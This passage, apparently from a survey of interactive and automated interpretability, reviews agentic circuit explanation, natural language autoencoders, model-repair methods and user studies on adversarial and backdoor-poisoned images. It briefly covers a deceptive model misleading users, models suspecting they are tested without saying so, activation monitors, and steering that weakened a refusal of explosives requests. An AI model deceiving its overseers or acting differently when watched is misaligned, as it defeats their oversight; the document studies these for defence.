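| Name the person who receives something | GPT-2 small | 18 heads |
| Name the person who receives something | Pythia-160M | 14 heads |
| Choose a later year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs |
| Complete an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads |
| Name an object's colour | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads |
| Track which object is in which box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads |

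For comparison, Claude also wrote descriptions in a single pass, from a fixed set of results that included patches with ten randomly chosen prompts. GPT-5 then matched each description to one of the roles in the original study. The agent and the single-pass method both did fairly well, though neither consistently matched the experts. Choosing its own experiments gave the agent no consistent advantage on this measure.

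### Why agreement with published results can mislead

One reason Haklay and colleagues distrust the measure is that the published answers may be wrong or incomplete. The original study of Pythia described one head as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. In a check on 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that described this head more accurately would have scored lower.

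The measure also does not account for how a system reached its answer. For the name task, the agent tried prompts about companies instead of people to see whether a head's role extended to them. A system that answers in a single pass cannot run such tests, but it gets the same score if its description matches.

The most serious problem is that the models can recall published findings. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the GPT-2 name circuit without giving it any results, it listed particular heads and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the published work. For the box task, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one. The agent's working had given no sign that it recognised the name task, and its descriptions mostly used different terms from the original paper.

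To separate memory from evidence, they corrupted the tools' results on the name task:

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy fell sharply only when α rose above 0.7. The fall shows that the systems used the results, since noise would not have affected pure recall. The stability below 0.7 is harder to interpret. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9. At α = 0.7, "Mary" would have a probability of about 0.27 and a random word about 0.63. Over ten prompts, the random word would change while the correct name kept appearing near the top, so a careful reader could still find the pattern. Claude may have done that, or it may have filled the gaps from memory.

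Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a score that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They exchange the weights that determine where each head attends (KQ) separately from those that determine what it writes (OV), and define the distance between heads as

½ ( √JSD(KQ) + √JSD(OV) )

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the exchange changes the model's next-token probabilities, and is zero if they don't change. In a good grouping, heads are close to others in their own group and far from the rest. If *a* is a head's average distance to its own group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group, the head scores (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), which lies between −1 and 1. The table shows the average scores.

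| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Names, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping on every task, but again neither consistently beats the other. The score cannot replace the original measure because it measures only the grouping, so a system that grouped the heads correctly but labelled them wrongly would still get full marks.

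### Agents that look for features

Haklay and colleagues told their agent which components to explain, while InterpAgent also searches for them. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe this system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026). It splits the work between two agents, which mostly examine features from sparse autoencoders. To find features related to Spanish, for example, one agent compares activations on Spanish prompts with those on other prompts and keeps features with a large, statistically reliable difference.

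The other agent explains a feature by testing hypotheses about it. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them all. It then scores the hypothesis on seven measures and revises it. One measure is how well another language model can use the hypothesis to predict which texts activate the feature. One feature was first labelled "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The revised label added that the feature responds to informal French in discussions of technical problems.

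Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label ranked first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because up to four revised labels competed with one original. If all five were equally good, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time. The Gemini and Claude results are close to that, and the Claude figure comes from only 60 features. With GPT-4o mini, the original ranked first more often than the label from any single round of revision. A fairer test would compare the original with only the final revision, on new prompts.

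The most direct evidence comes from an intervention. The agent found a direction related to requests about explosives, and steering against it weakened the model's refusal of one such request. The model still refused an unrelated illicit request and answered harmless ones. This shows that the direction affected behaviour, though in very few displayed cases.

### Explanation as a conversation

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) uses "agentic interpretability" to mean a conversation in which a language model actively helps a person understand it. The model keeps track of what the person knows and finds confusing, and the person gradually learns to anticipate the model's behaviour. An interpretability agent, by contrast, may investigate another model without a person taking part.

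Kim and colleagues start from teaching, where a tutor can find out what a student already knows and adjust, while someone writing a single explanation has to guess. This would matter most if models came to use concepts that people do not have. In one of their hypothetical examples, a chess program teaches a strategy that no human has used by setting puzzles just beyond the player's current ability. They also value understanding for its own sake, so that people keep up with the systems they use, whereas most interpretability researchers treat it as a means to debugging or trust.

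The approach relies on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues accept that a deceptive model could mislead the user or leave out important behaviour, and say that methods that inspect a model's internals may suit high-stakes safety work better. They also suggest combining the two by changing a model's activations while asking it to explain the effects, and looking for contradictions between its explanation and the measurements. They report no experiment testing this, and it would depend on researchers understanding the measurements well enough to recognise a false explanation.

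Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, object that the resulting interpretation depends on how the conversation goes. Two people who ask different follow-up questions may get different accounts, which makes results hard to reproduce and methods hard to compare. Kim and colleagues had acknowledged much of this problem, and they suggest using language models to stand in for users in some tests, measuring success on practical tasks such as debugging, and ending each conversation with a written report that others can check.

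The objection is weaker when every answer comes from a recorded operation. Two users of TalkToModel may explore different groups of patients, but anyone can rerun their queries on the same model and data. Users can still get a one-sided picture from the questions they choose. When a model generates a free-text explanation of its own output, there may be no calculation to rerun. Zhu and colleagues add that a fluent explanation may not reflect the computation that produced the output, and that extending the conversation does not fix this.

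### Turning activations into text

Other systems produce text from a model's activations, so they do not depend on the model's self-reports. Activation Oracles are language models trained to answer free-form questions about an activation. Their main limitation, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, is that training requires questions with known answers, such as what the text that produced an activation said. The questions that interest an auditor, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested, usually have no known answer, so the oracle has to generalise from easier ones.

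A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, avoids the need for answers. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation *h* into a text *z*, and the reconstructor tries to recover *h* from *z* alone. Training minimises the average squared error

‖ *h* − reconstruction(*z*) ‖²

Both models first train on ordinary summaries of the text that produced each activation. After full training, the reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. At 70%, the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always output the average activation.

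Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that earlier tools such as sparse autoencoders return complex objects that researchers still have to interpret, whereas natural language autoencoders return text that anyone can read. These texts are composable because the reconstructor can turn them back into activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this to test an explanation. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyme. Before the second line began, the NLA's text already mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and "habit" with "house" in the text, turned both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. About half the time, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead, so the text had captured something the model used, but not its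 whole plan.

NLAs have also led researchers to faults they could confirm independently. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's texts kept referring to a Russian-speaking user well before any Russian appeared in the answer, so researchers searched the training data. They found questions translated into English but paired with answers left in the original language.

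The texts also contain false details. For a passage about a dynasty, an NLA may name a king the passage never mentions. The training objective allows this because a wrong name can still help the reconstructor if it conveys the right theme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that claims are more likely to be true if they recur at neighbouring tokens. They read the texts for general themes and recurring claims, and check important claims by other methods.

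NLAs sometimes indicate that a model suspects it is being tested, although its written answer doesn't mention this. Nobody can observe the suspicion directly, so the researchers checked whether the signal varied as expected. It was more common in test conversations than in real use, and became rarer when they made the tests more realistic. In a separate experiment, agents with NLAs were better than agents without them at finding out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. This is a more practical test than agreement with published descriptions, because the researchers had created the fault and knew its cause.

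Anthropic now gives this kind of work priority over its older aim of fully explaining how networks function. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says this is partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Tools that translate activations into text already underlie monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models. The team considers them useful but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

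## Turning a finding into a change to the model

If a user discovers with i-Algebra that a classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them, they have to fix the classifier by other means. Zhang and colleagues let users change inputs and flag suspicious training examples, but none of their operators changes the model. The selection operator retrains an output layer, but only in a shortened copy of the model.

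Huang and colleagues divide interaction with a network's internals into three kinds. Inspecting means reading the internals without altering them. Steering means changing activations to shift behaviour, usually by an adjustable amount. Editing means making a targeted change to activations or weights. Of the 11 existing interfaces they list, only three serve lay users. Two of these allow only inspection, and the third, TalkTuner, also lets people adjust what a chatbot has inferred about them, such as their demographic group. None of the three allows editing, and none of the 11 works on a network's weights.

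Some edits to a model's behaviour are temporary. Huang and colleagues class Assistant Axis as an editing tool, but it limits certain activations while a chatbot is running, so its effect ends with the run, as do the effects of steering and ablation. A lasting repair has to change the weights or something else the system uses for every new input. Researchers have tried correcting a model's explanations during training, correcting the concepts it detects, repairing its training data and editing the trained network directly.

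### Correcting explanations during training

Users normally teach a classifier by supplying correct labels. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) added feedback on explanations to address predictions that are right for the wrong reasons. Its method, CAIPI, shows the user a prediction with its explanation, and the user marks features that the model relies on but should not. CAIPI then adds copies of the example to the training data, with the marked features changed and the label kept. If the user marks the snow in a picture of a wolf, the copies might show the same wolf on sand or grass, still labelled "wolf".

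Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had put the correction into the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

loss = prediction error + λ Σₙ Σ_d ( *A*ₙ_d · ∂/∂*x*ₙ_d Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ )² + penalty on large weights

Here *A*ₙ_d is 1 if the user has marked feature *d* of example *n* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*ₙₖ is the predicted probability of class *k*. The middle term grows when a small change in a marked feature would alter the log probabilities, and λ sets the term's weight.

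Suppose a two-class model computes the log-odds of "wolf" as a weighted sum of the features, with weight *w* on snow, and predicts "wolf" with probability *p*. The penalty for one example is then λ(1 − 2*p*)²*w*². With λ = 1, *w* = 3 and *p* = 0.9, the penalty is 5.76. Reducing *w* to 1 while other features keep *p* the same lowers it to 0.64. At *p* = 0.5 the penalty is zero for any *w*, because the changes in the two log probabilities cancel, so the penalty mainly affects confident predictions.

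Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training images the shade of the square depended on the digit, and in the test images it was random. The network scored 99.6% on the training images but 55% on the test images. Marking the squares as irrelevant raised test accuracy to 96%, the same as when the network was trained on ordinary digits. This was a favourable case because the researchers had planted the misleading cue and knew exactly where it was.

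*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) objects that penalising wrong reasons does not necessarily teach the right ones. A model that can no longer use snow to identify a wolf might use the trees behind it instead. If people already know the misleading cue, the paper recommends removing it from the data and training on the edited data.

In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) tested CAIPI, the penalty, and the two combined on a classifier that labels photographs of people as male or female. They simulated user feedback with masks that mark everything outside the person as irrelevant. The overlap score below is 1 when the highlighted region matches the person exactly and 0 when the two do not overlap.

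| Version of the classifier | Overlap | Accuracy | Women's share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.316 | 74.58% | 53.8% |
| CAIPI, setting with the best overlap | 0.502 | 66.10% | 52.0% |
| CAIPI, setting with the best accuracy | 0.343 | 75.42% | 52.8% |
| Combination, setting with the best accuracy | 0.463 | 74.85% | 53.2% |

The version with the best-looking explanations lost more than eight points of accuracy. Only two of the 22 settings were more accurate than the original classifier, and the larger gain amounts to one or two more test photographs classified correctly. The combination in the last row looks like the best compromise, but its overlap score comes from a different explanation method, so it is not strictly comparable with the original's.

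Satriani and colleagues also read the more even split of errors between men and women as a gain in fairness. But the version with the best overlap made more errors for both groups. Misclassified women rose from 13.7% to 17.6% of all test photographs, and misclassified men from 11.7% to 16.3%.

### Correcting a concept

A concept bottleneck model makes its predictions from a short list of named concepts. One part of the model, *g*, detects the concepts in an input, and another, *f*, predicts the class from them:

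*ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*))

A user can replace any detected value, and the prediction becomes *f*(*c̃*), where *c̃* is the corrected list. Suppose a model distinguishes two species of sparrow with the score 2·(striped chest) + (white throat) − 1.5, where a positive score means a Savannah sparrow. If it detects the white throat but misses the striped chest, the score is −0.5. Ticking "striped chest" raises the score to 1.5 and corrects the predicted species.

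*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) found that such corrections substantially raised accuracy in most versions of the model, but did not help a version trained to prioritise correct labels far above correct concepts. In another comparison, models with similar accuracy on both labels and concepts responded differently to corrections, so accuracy alone does not indicate how well a model can be corrected. One possible reason is that a concept's name may not match what its value represents. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* that when the list of concepts is long enough, a model can predict accurately even if random weights produce the concept values. Ticking "striped chest" in such a model would change an arbitrary number rather than the model's estimate of whether the chest is striped.

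In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) gave 705 people models with six concepts. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent and the other told two species of sparrow apart. The table shows how often people were right.

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Prediction | 81% | 79% |
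| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

The differences between the three kinds of help were not statistically significant overall. People who could change the sparrow concepts did so more often when the model had detected them wrongly (33%) than when it had detected them correctly (5%). They classified 88% of birds correctly when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. With the emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are more subjective, accuracy was 82% when they changed at least one concept and 83% when they changed none. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did.

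Correcting a model can also make people too willing to agree with it. In the lay-user study in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), people agreed with the model more after changing concepts, but their accuracy improved only when they used the less accurate model.

These corrections apply to one input, so the model will make the same mistake on the next striped chest. In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023) store each correction together with the network's internal encoding of the image. If the encoding of a new image is close enough to a stored one, the system applies the same correction. In their main test on bird photographs, simulated corrections raised average accuracy from 64.8% to 69.1%. Among the images that received a stored correction, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 88.7%. Fine-tuning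 the network, which takes more computation, raised overall accuracy to 74.7%.

### Repairing the training data

Sometimes a user notices only that a total looks wrong. For example, a company might use a classifier to count the customers who are likely to leave, and the count might drop suddenly because a change to its website has corrupted new training records. Wu, Flokas and colleagues (2020), in *Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0*, built a system called Rain that starts from complaints of this kind. The user states that a value in a query's result should be higher, lower or equal to some number, or that a row should not be there. Rain then looks for the smallest set of training records whose removal would resolve the complaint:

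minimise |Δ| subject to complaint(*Q*(*D*; *T* \ Δ)) = true

Here *T* is the training data, Δ the records to remove, *D* the data being queried and *Q* the query. Trying every possible Δ could mean retraining the model 2^|*T*| times. Rain instead estimates the effect of removing each record, removes those most likely to resolve the complaint, retrains the model and repeats.

The estimates come from influence functions, which predict how a model's weights would change without retraining it. If *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, removing a record *z* changes the weights θ by approximately

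*H*⁻¹ · ∇loss(*z*, θ)

The simplest example is a model that is a single number, fitted to ten labels by least squares. If six labels are 1 and four are 0, the model is their average, 0.6. With half the squared error as the loss, *H* is 10 and the gradient for a label of 1 is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The estimate after removing one such label is 0.6 − 0.04 = 0.56, and retraining gives 5/9, or 0.556. If five labels of 1 are removed at once, the estimate is 0.4, but retraining gives 0.2. The estimate gets worse as more records are removed, so it helps to retrain along the way.

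A complaint about a total does not identify which predictions are wrong. Suppose a classifier predicts that three out of ten customers will leave, and the user says the answer should be five. Changing any two of the other seven predictions would correct the total, and there are 21 such pairs. One version of Rain first picks the predictions to blame, then traces them to training records, so it can start from the wrong pair. The other version directly estimates each training record's effect on the complaint. Wu and colleagues found that the direct version outperformed the alternatives, including in tests where some alternatives found none of the bad records.

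The smallest set of deletions that resolves a complaint may consist of good records. If a user complains that the average of 0.6 should be at most 0.5, removing any two of the labels equal to 1 will resolve the complaint, even if those labels are correct. Someone therefore has to check the records before deleting them.

Correcting a label keeps the rest of the record. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*, use influence functions to update a model after people correct concept labels in its training data, remove a concept, or add or remove examples. For corrected labels, the update to the concept detector is

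*g*_new = *g* − *H*⁻¹ Σ ( gradient with the corrected label − gradient with the old label )

In the averaging example, changing one label from 1 to 0 gives 0.6 − (0.6 + 0.4)/10 = 0.5, exactly what retraining would give. For a deep network, the result only approximates retraining. Lin and colleagues then update the part of the model that predicts the class, because its inputs have changed. This changes how the model detects the concept in future inputs, whereas correcting one prediction would not.

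### Editing weights and removing features

Users can also repair a network by removing a direction in its activations that represents something irrelevant, such as snow. If *d* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and *W* is the weight matrix that reads the activations, replacing *W* with

*W*(*I* − *d d*ᵀ)

has the same effect on that layer as removing the direction from every activation. This makes an ablation permanent. In work on sparse feature circuits, which trace how sparse autoencoder features combine to produce a behaviour, a person reads the features and switches off those that should not matter for the task. Huang and colleagues caution that one concept may be split across several features, so removing the most obvious one can leave others in place.

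Delzer and Bender (2026) compared this kind of removal with other repairs in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, using image classifiers trained on small datasets with a strong misleading cue. P-ClArC finds the direction associated with the cue and removes it. RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to that direction during further training. Counterfactual knowledge distillation creates altered images and adds them to the training data, much as CAIPI does. These three methods generally did better than two established ones that do not use explanations, and counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistently effective. This favours changing the data over removing a direction from the network, at least for image classifiers.

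Other edits change what a network does with one particular input. Suppose a layer turns activation *k* into *Wk* and the user wants it to produce *v*. The smallest change to the weights that achieves this is

*W*_new = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*) *k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Any other activation *q* then receives the same change multiplied by (*k*ᵀ*q*)/(*k*ᵀ*k*). For *k* = (1, 0), an activation of (0.8, 0.6) gets 80% of the change and (0, 1) gets none. After an edit that changes the model's answer about where the Eiffel Tower is, a rephrased question about the tower should get the new answer, but a question about the Louvre should not. If both questions produce activations equally similar to *k*, the edit applies the same change to both.

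### Checking a revision

The way to find such side effects is to run the same queries before and after the change, on the repaired case, on similar cases and on unrelated ones. The classifier from the invented volcano session can serve as an example. Its output is

*f* = sand + 4·sand·water − 3·mountain

A positive output means "sandbar" and a negative one "volcano". It wrongly gives 2 for a volcano behind a sandy shore with water. Consider three possible revisions:

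- Revision A weakens the joint effect of sand and water, giving sand + sand·water − 3·mountain.
- Revision B subtracts 3 from every output.
- Revision C changes how the model uses sand and water, giving 2·sand − 2·water + 4·sand·water − 3·mountain.

The similar photographs below differ from the repaired one in a single feature, and the unrelated ones in two. Wrong answers are in bold.

| Photograph | Original | A | B | C |
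|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired case: volcano, sand and water | **2** | −1 | −1 | **1** |
| Similar: volcano and sand | −2 | −2 | −5 | −1 |
| Similar: volcano and water | −3 | −3 | −6 | −5 |
| Similar: sandbar with water | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Unrelated: dry sandbar | 1 | 1 | **−2** | 2 |
| Unrelated: volcano alone | −3 | −3 | −6 | −3 |
| Map of the repaired case (sand, water, mountain) | (3, 2, −3) | (1.5, 0.5, −3) | (3, 2, −3) | (4, 0, −3) |

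Revision A fixes the error without causing another. Revision B also fixes it and gets all the similar photographs right, but it gets the dry sandbar wrong. A user who tested only the volcano and similar photographs would have accepted B.

C still makes the original mistake, and blanking out the water still changes its answer to "volcano", even though its map gives water a score of 0, which is what a user worried about water would most like to see. Water scores 0 because it now lowers the output by 2 when there is no sand and raises it by 2 when there is, and the Shapley value averages the two. B's map is identical to the original's even though the prediction has changed, because a constant does not affect Shapley values.

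Revision C is contrived, but training that penalises explanations directly can produce something similar. The penalty of Ross and colleagues depends only on the slope at each training example. If a score rises with the amount of snow until snow fills half the picture and then stays level, a photograph full of snow incurs no penalty, even though removing the snow would change the score. If training has been adjusting an explanation, that explanation is therefore poor evidence that the repair worked. The user should test the behaviour itself, for example on photographs of wolves without snow and huskies in snow.

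Real repairs can also make a model less accurate. In the tests by Satriani and colleagues, 20 of the 22 revised classifiers were less accurate than the original. Whether a repair is worthwhile depends partly on the model's original accuracy. Suppose a repair fixes half of a model's errors but spoils a tenth of its correct answers. If the model had classified 750 of 1,000 photographs correctly, the repair would fix 125 errors and cause 75. If it had classified 900 correctly, the repair would fix 50 errors and cause 90.

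Steinmann and colleagues designed their memory of corrections to avoid introducing new errors. They count a reused correction as valid only if it does not make a right prediction wrong. They choose the maximum distance for reusing a correction so that this holds on the training data, but it may not hold for new images. In general, even if a revision causes no new errors on 300 randomly chosen unrelated photographs, the true rate of new errors on such photographs could still be as high as about 1%.

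The examples that matter most for repairing a model are often the hardest to collect. If nearly all the wolves in a dataset stand in snow, nearly all the wolves set aside for testing will too. Delzer and Bender found that having so few exceptions made choosing between repaired models and tuning their settings unreliable. With only five snowy huskies, for instance, one changed prediction moves the accuracy for that group by 20 percentage points. Most of the methods they tested also need labels showing which images contain the misleading cue. An automated tool for finding those groups struggled with complex cues and very small groups.

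*BiasFlow* (2026) points out that a classifier can do well on its worst-served group while its internal layers still encode the misleading attribute. A hair-colour classifier, for example, may still encode whether a person is male. The encoded attribute does no harm while it does not affect the output, but the classifier could start to rely on it again if someone later retrains the last layer on unbalanced data.

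## User tests on conflicting models, adversarial inputs and poisoned data

Zhang and colleagues tested whether i-Algebra helps people notice what is wrong with a model in three studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. In each study, 50 workers read instructions on the task and the queries, then completed a total of 1,250 assignments.

| | Conflicting models | Adversarial inputs | Poisoned data |
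|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which of two models is right about this image? | Has someone altered this image? | Is this training image poisoned? |
| Images | 50 from CIFAR10 | 100 from ImageNet, half of them altered | CIFAR10 images that an automatic filter had misjudged |
| Model | two VGG19 networks | ResNet50 | VGG19 |
| i-Algebra query | anti-join of the two models | selection with projection | selection |
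| Comparison | each model's ordinary map | the ordinary map | none |
| Reported result | accuracy up by about 30% | accuracy up by about 26% | accuracy of 58.6% |

Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the first two increases are in per cent or percentage points. The accuracy axes of their charts end at 0.7. A rise of 30 points to 70% would mean that workers started at 40%, worse than guessing, so the increases are probably relative. In that case, workers with ordinary maps were right at most 54% of the time about the conflicting models and 56% of the time about the altered images, where guessing gives 50%. Workers using i-Algebra did better but still got at least 30% of the images wrong. The paper gives no margins of error and doesn't explain how the assignments were divided between i-Algebra and the ordinary maps, or whether the same workers used both.

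### Which of two models is right

The two VGG19 networks disagreed on 946 of CIFAR10's test images. The weaker network was right on 261 of these, the stronger on 565, and neither on 120. Zhang and colleagues chose 25 images that the weaker network had classified correctly and 25 that the stronger one had classified correctly. Workers saw either an ordinary map from each network or the two-model anti-join, whose printed formula mixes one model's attributions with the general gap between the two.

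Always siding with the stronger network is a much simpler rule, and it would have worked about as well on the full set of disagreements. When exactly one network was right, it was the stronger one 68% of the time, and anyone could have identified the stronger network by testing both on labelled images. The even split in the study removed this advantage.

Workers may also have been able to answer without reading the maps. If they saw the photograph and both predicted labels, such as "deer" and "cat", they only had to decide which animal it was. The paper does not specify whether they saw the labels. A score of 70% is low if they did, even for tiny pictures, but if they didn't, they lacked the evidence that would have helped them most.

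According to the paper's introduction, i-Algebra cut the time per task by more than 29%, but the results section reports no significant change. Both can be true only if the times varied so much that a 29% drop could be due to chance.

### Spotting altered images

For the adversarial inputs, workers could choose a layer of ResNet50 and a window of the image, and i-Algebra returned the map for that choice. The comparison favoured i-Algebra because the attack kept the ordinary heat map looking normal but wasn't designed to fool the extra views that i-Algebra provided.

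Zhang and colleagues argue that it would be hard to fool all the views at once, but they did not test an attacker who knew about the extra views and tried to fool them all. They also note that stronger attacks often defeat existing defences. Letting users choose the window might help, because an attacker cannot know in advance where they will look, but only a test against attacks that adapt to i-Algebra would show whether it does.

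The extra views also raised the average time per image from 60 to 304 seconds, so checking 100 images would take more than eight hours instead of less than two. Zhang and colleagues consider this worthwhile, and a rough calculation partly supports them. Five people could each judge an image from its ordinary map in about the same total time as one person using i-Algebra. If each were right 53% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be right 56% of the time, whereas a 26% improvement on 53% would be 67%.

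Half the test images were altered, but altered images are usually rare. If one image in a hundred were altered, and people judged 67% of both altered and clean images correctly, about 98% of the images they flagged as altered would be clean.

### Spectral signatures

The study of poisoned data started from spectral signatures, an automatic filter that Tran, Li and Mądry introduced in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). A network trained on poisoned data learns to treat the trigger as strong evidence for a class, so poisoned images tend to produce unusual activations in the later layers, even when their pixels do not stand out.

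For each class, the method takes the activations *R*(*x*ᵢ) of every training image at a late layer, subtracts their average *R̄*, and finds the direction *v* in which they vary most. Each image then gets the score

τᵢ = ( (*R*(*x*ᵢ) − *R̄*) · *v* )²

Suppose nine clean images lie at 0 along this direction and one poisoned image lies at 5. The average is 0.5, so the clean images score 0.25 and the poisoned one scores 20.25. The analyst removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the network. Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times the maximum number of images they think could be poisoned, so they accept losing some clean ones.

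In tests on CIFAR10, they added 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. With a VGG network, the filter left between 0 and 23 of them, depending on the trigger and the classes. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) builds on the method and applies it to models that process code.

### A filter that did worse than chance

The same method performed very differently in the i-Algebra study. Zhang and colleagues report these counts:

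| | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the filter | 48 | 654 |
| Not flagged | 399 | 3,574 |

The following percentages are calculated from these counts and do not appear in the i-Algebra paper. Of the 4,675 images, 9.6% were poisoned, but only 6.8% of the flagged images were. Flagging 702 images at random would have caught about 67 poisoned ones, while the filter caught 48. Deleting the flagged images would have raised the poisoned share to 10.0%. The filter would still be worse than random if the table's rows and columns had been swapped by mistake.

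The workers were correcting an unusually bad filter. Zhang and colleagues call it "fairly inaccurate" but don't explain why. They departed from the original rule by flagging images more than 1.5 standard deviations from the centre. That change alone cannot explain the failure, because the original rule would have removed nearly the same number of images, about 670. The attack, the chosen layer or the software may be responsible.

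### What the workers added

Workers judged only images that the filter had got wrong. Their precision (the share of images they called poisoned that were poisoned) was 0.609, and their recall (the share of poisoned images they caught) was 0.634. Their accuracy was 0.586, and their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.622. The paper's introduction summarizes these results as detecting "over 60%" of the filter's mistakes.

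If these figures pool all the workers' answers, they imply that about 54% of the images were poisoned. (This and the estimates below are again not from the paper.) Someone who answered "poisoned" every time would have had an accuracy of 0.54 and an F1 score of 0.70, so the workers' accuracy was higher than that but their F1 score was lower. They flagged 63% of the poisoned images and 47% of the clean ones, which is only slightly better than guessing. If they reviewed all 4,675 images at those rates, seven out of eight flagged images would be clean.

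The choice of images is also unrealistic, because the researchers could pick out the filter's mistakes only by having poisoned the data themselves. Anyone who knew that every image in the set was a mistake could reverse the filter's answers and get them all right. Zhang and colleagues suggest elsewhere that people review the borderline cases, between 1.25 and 1.75 standard deviations from the centre. Testing users on those images would have been fairer, since an analyst can find them without knowing which are poisoned.

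The test also had no comparison group, so we cannot tell whether the maps helped. Attacks of this kind usually mislabel the poisoned images, for example by labelling a truck "deer", so people who saw only the picture and its label might have done as well.

### Interaction or extra information

None of the three studies isolates the effect of interaction. In the study of conflicting models, the query template had no settings to change, so a static picture could have shown workers the same result. In the study of altered images, workers had choices, but they also saw more maps than people in the comparison condition, so the extra maps might explain the whole gain.

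Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always improve accuracy*, 2024) later gave users both control and extra information in an experiment on bird photographs, and found no clear benefit. They asked 18 machine learning experts to judge whether a classifier's prediction was right. Those who could redirect the classifier to other parts of the image saw about three predictions on average instead of one. Their judgements were right 73.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for static explanations.

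Psychologists use a yoked control to separate the effect of choosing from the effect of the information seen. One person chooses what to look at, and another sees the same material for the same time without choosing. Either person may learn more. In *Do it yourself*, Brod, Holstein and colleagues (2025) had 95 children either predict how much water objects would displace or watch closely matched predictions by a fictitious child. When applying what they had learned to new tasks, the children who had made predictions scored 75% and those who had watched scored 67%. In *Word learning from a tablet app*, by contrast, toddlers learned words better when the app followed another child's choices.

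A study of i-Algebra could use five groups, all judging the same images:

| Group | What people see |
|---|---|
| Image only | the photograph and the predicted label |
| Ordinary map | the same, with one attribution map |
| Fixed maps | the same, with a set of extra maps chosen in advance |
| Own queries | the answers to queries they write themselves |
| Replay | another person's queries and answers, in the same order and for the same time |

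Suppose people were right 57% of the time with the ordinary map, 67% with the replay and 69% with their own queries. Extra information and time would then account for 10 points of the gain, and choosing the queries for the other 2. If the fixed maps also gave 67%, a static page of maps would be almost as good as i-Algebra and much easier to use.

The image-only group matters because people can do worse with a bad map than with no map. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that, in experiments with 1,150 Mechanical Turk workers, uninformative maps made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions. An ordinary map that an attacker has disguised might have a similar effect. If so, part of i-Algebra's gain would come from the comparison map making users perform worse.

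The study would need about 1,400 independent judgements per group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 65% accuracy from 70%, and more if each person makes many judgements. It should also include attacks that adapt to the extra views, and some batches in which altered images are rare.

### What people can see for themselves

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a survey of 330 people, who each looked at 50 bird photographs and judged which had been altered. The alterations changed each colour value by at most 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps on a scale of 255. People identified over 80% of the images with the largest changes but did poorly on those with the smallest.

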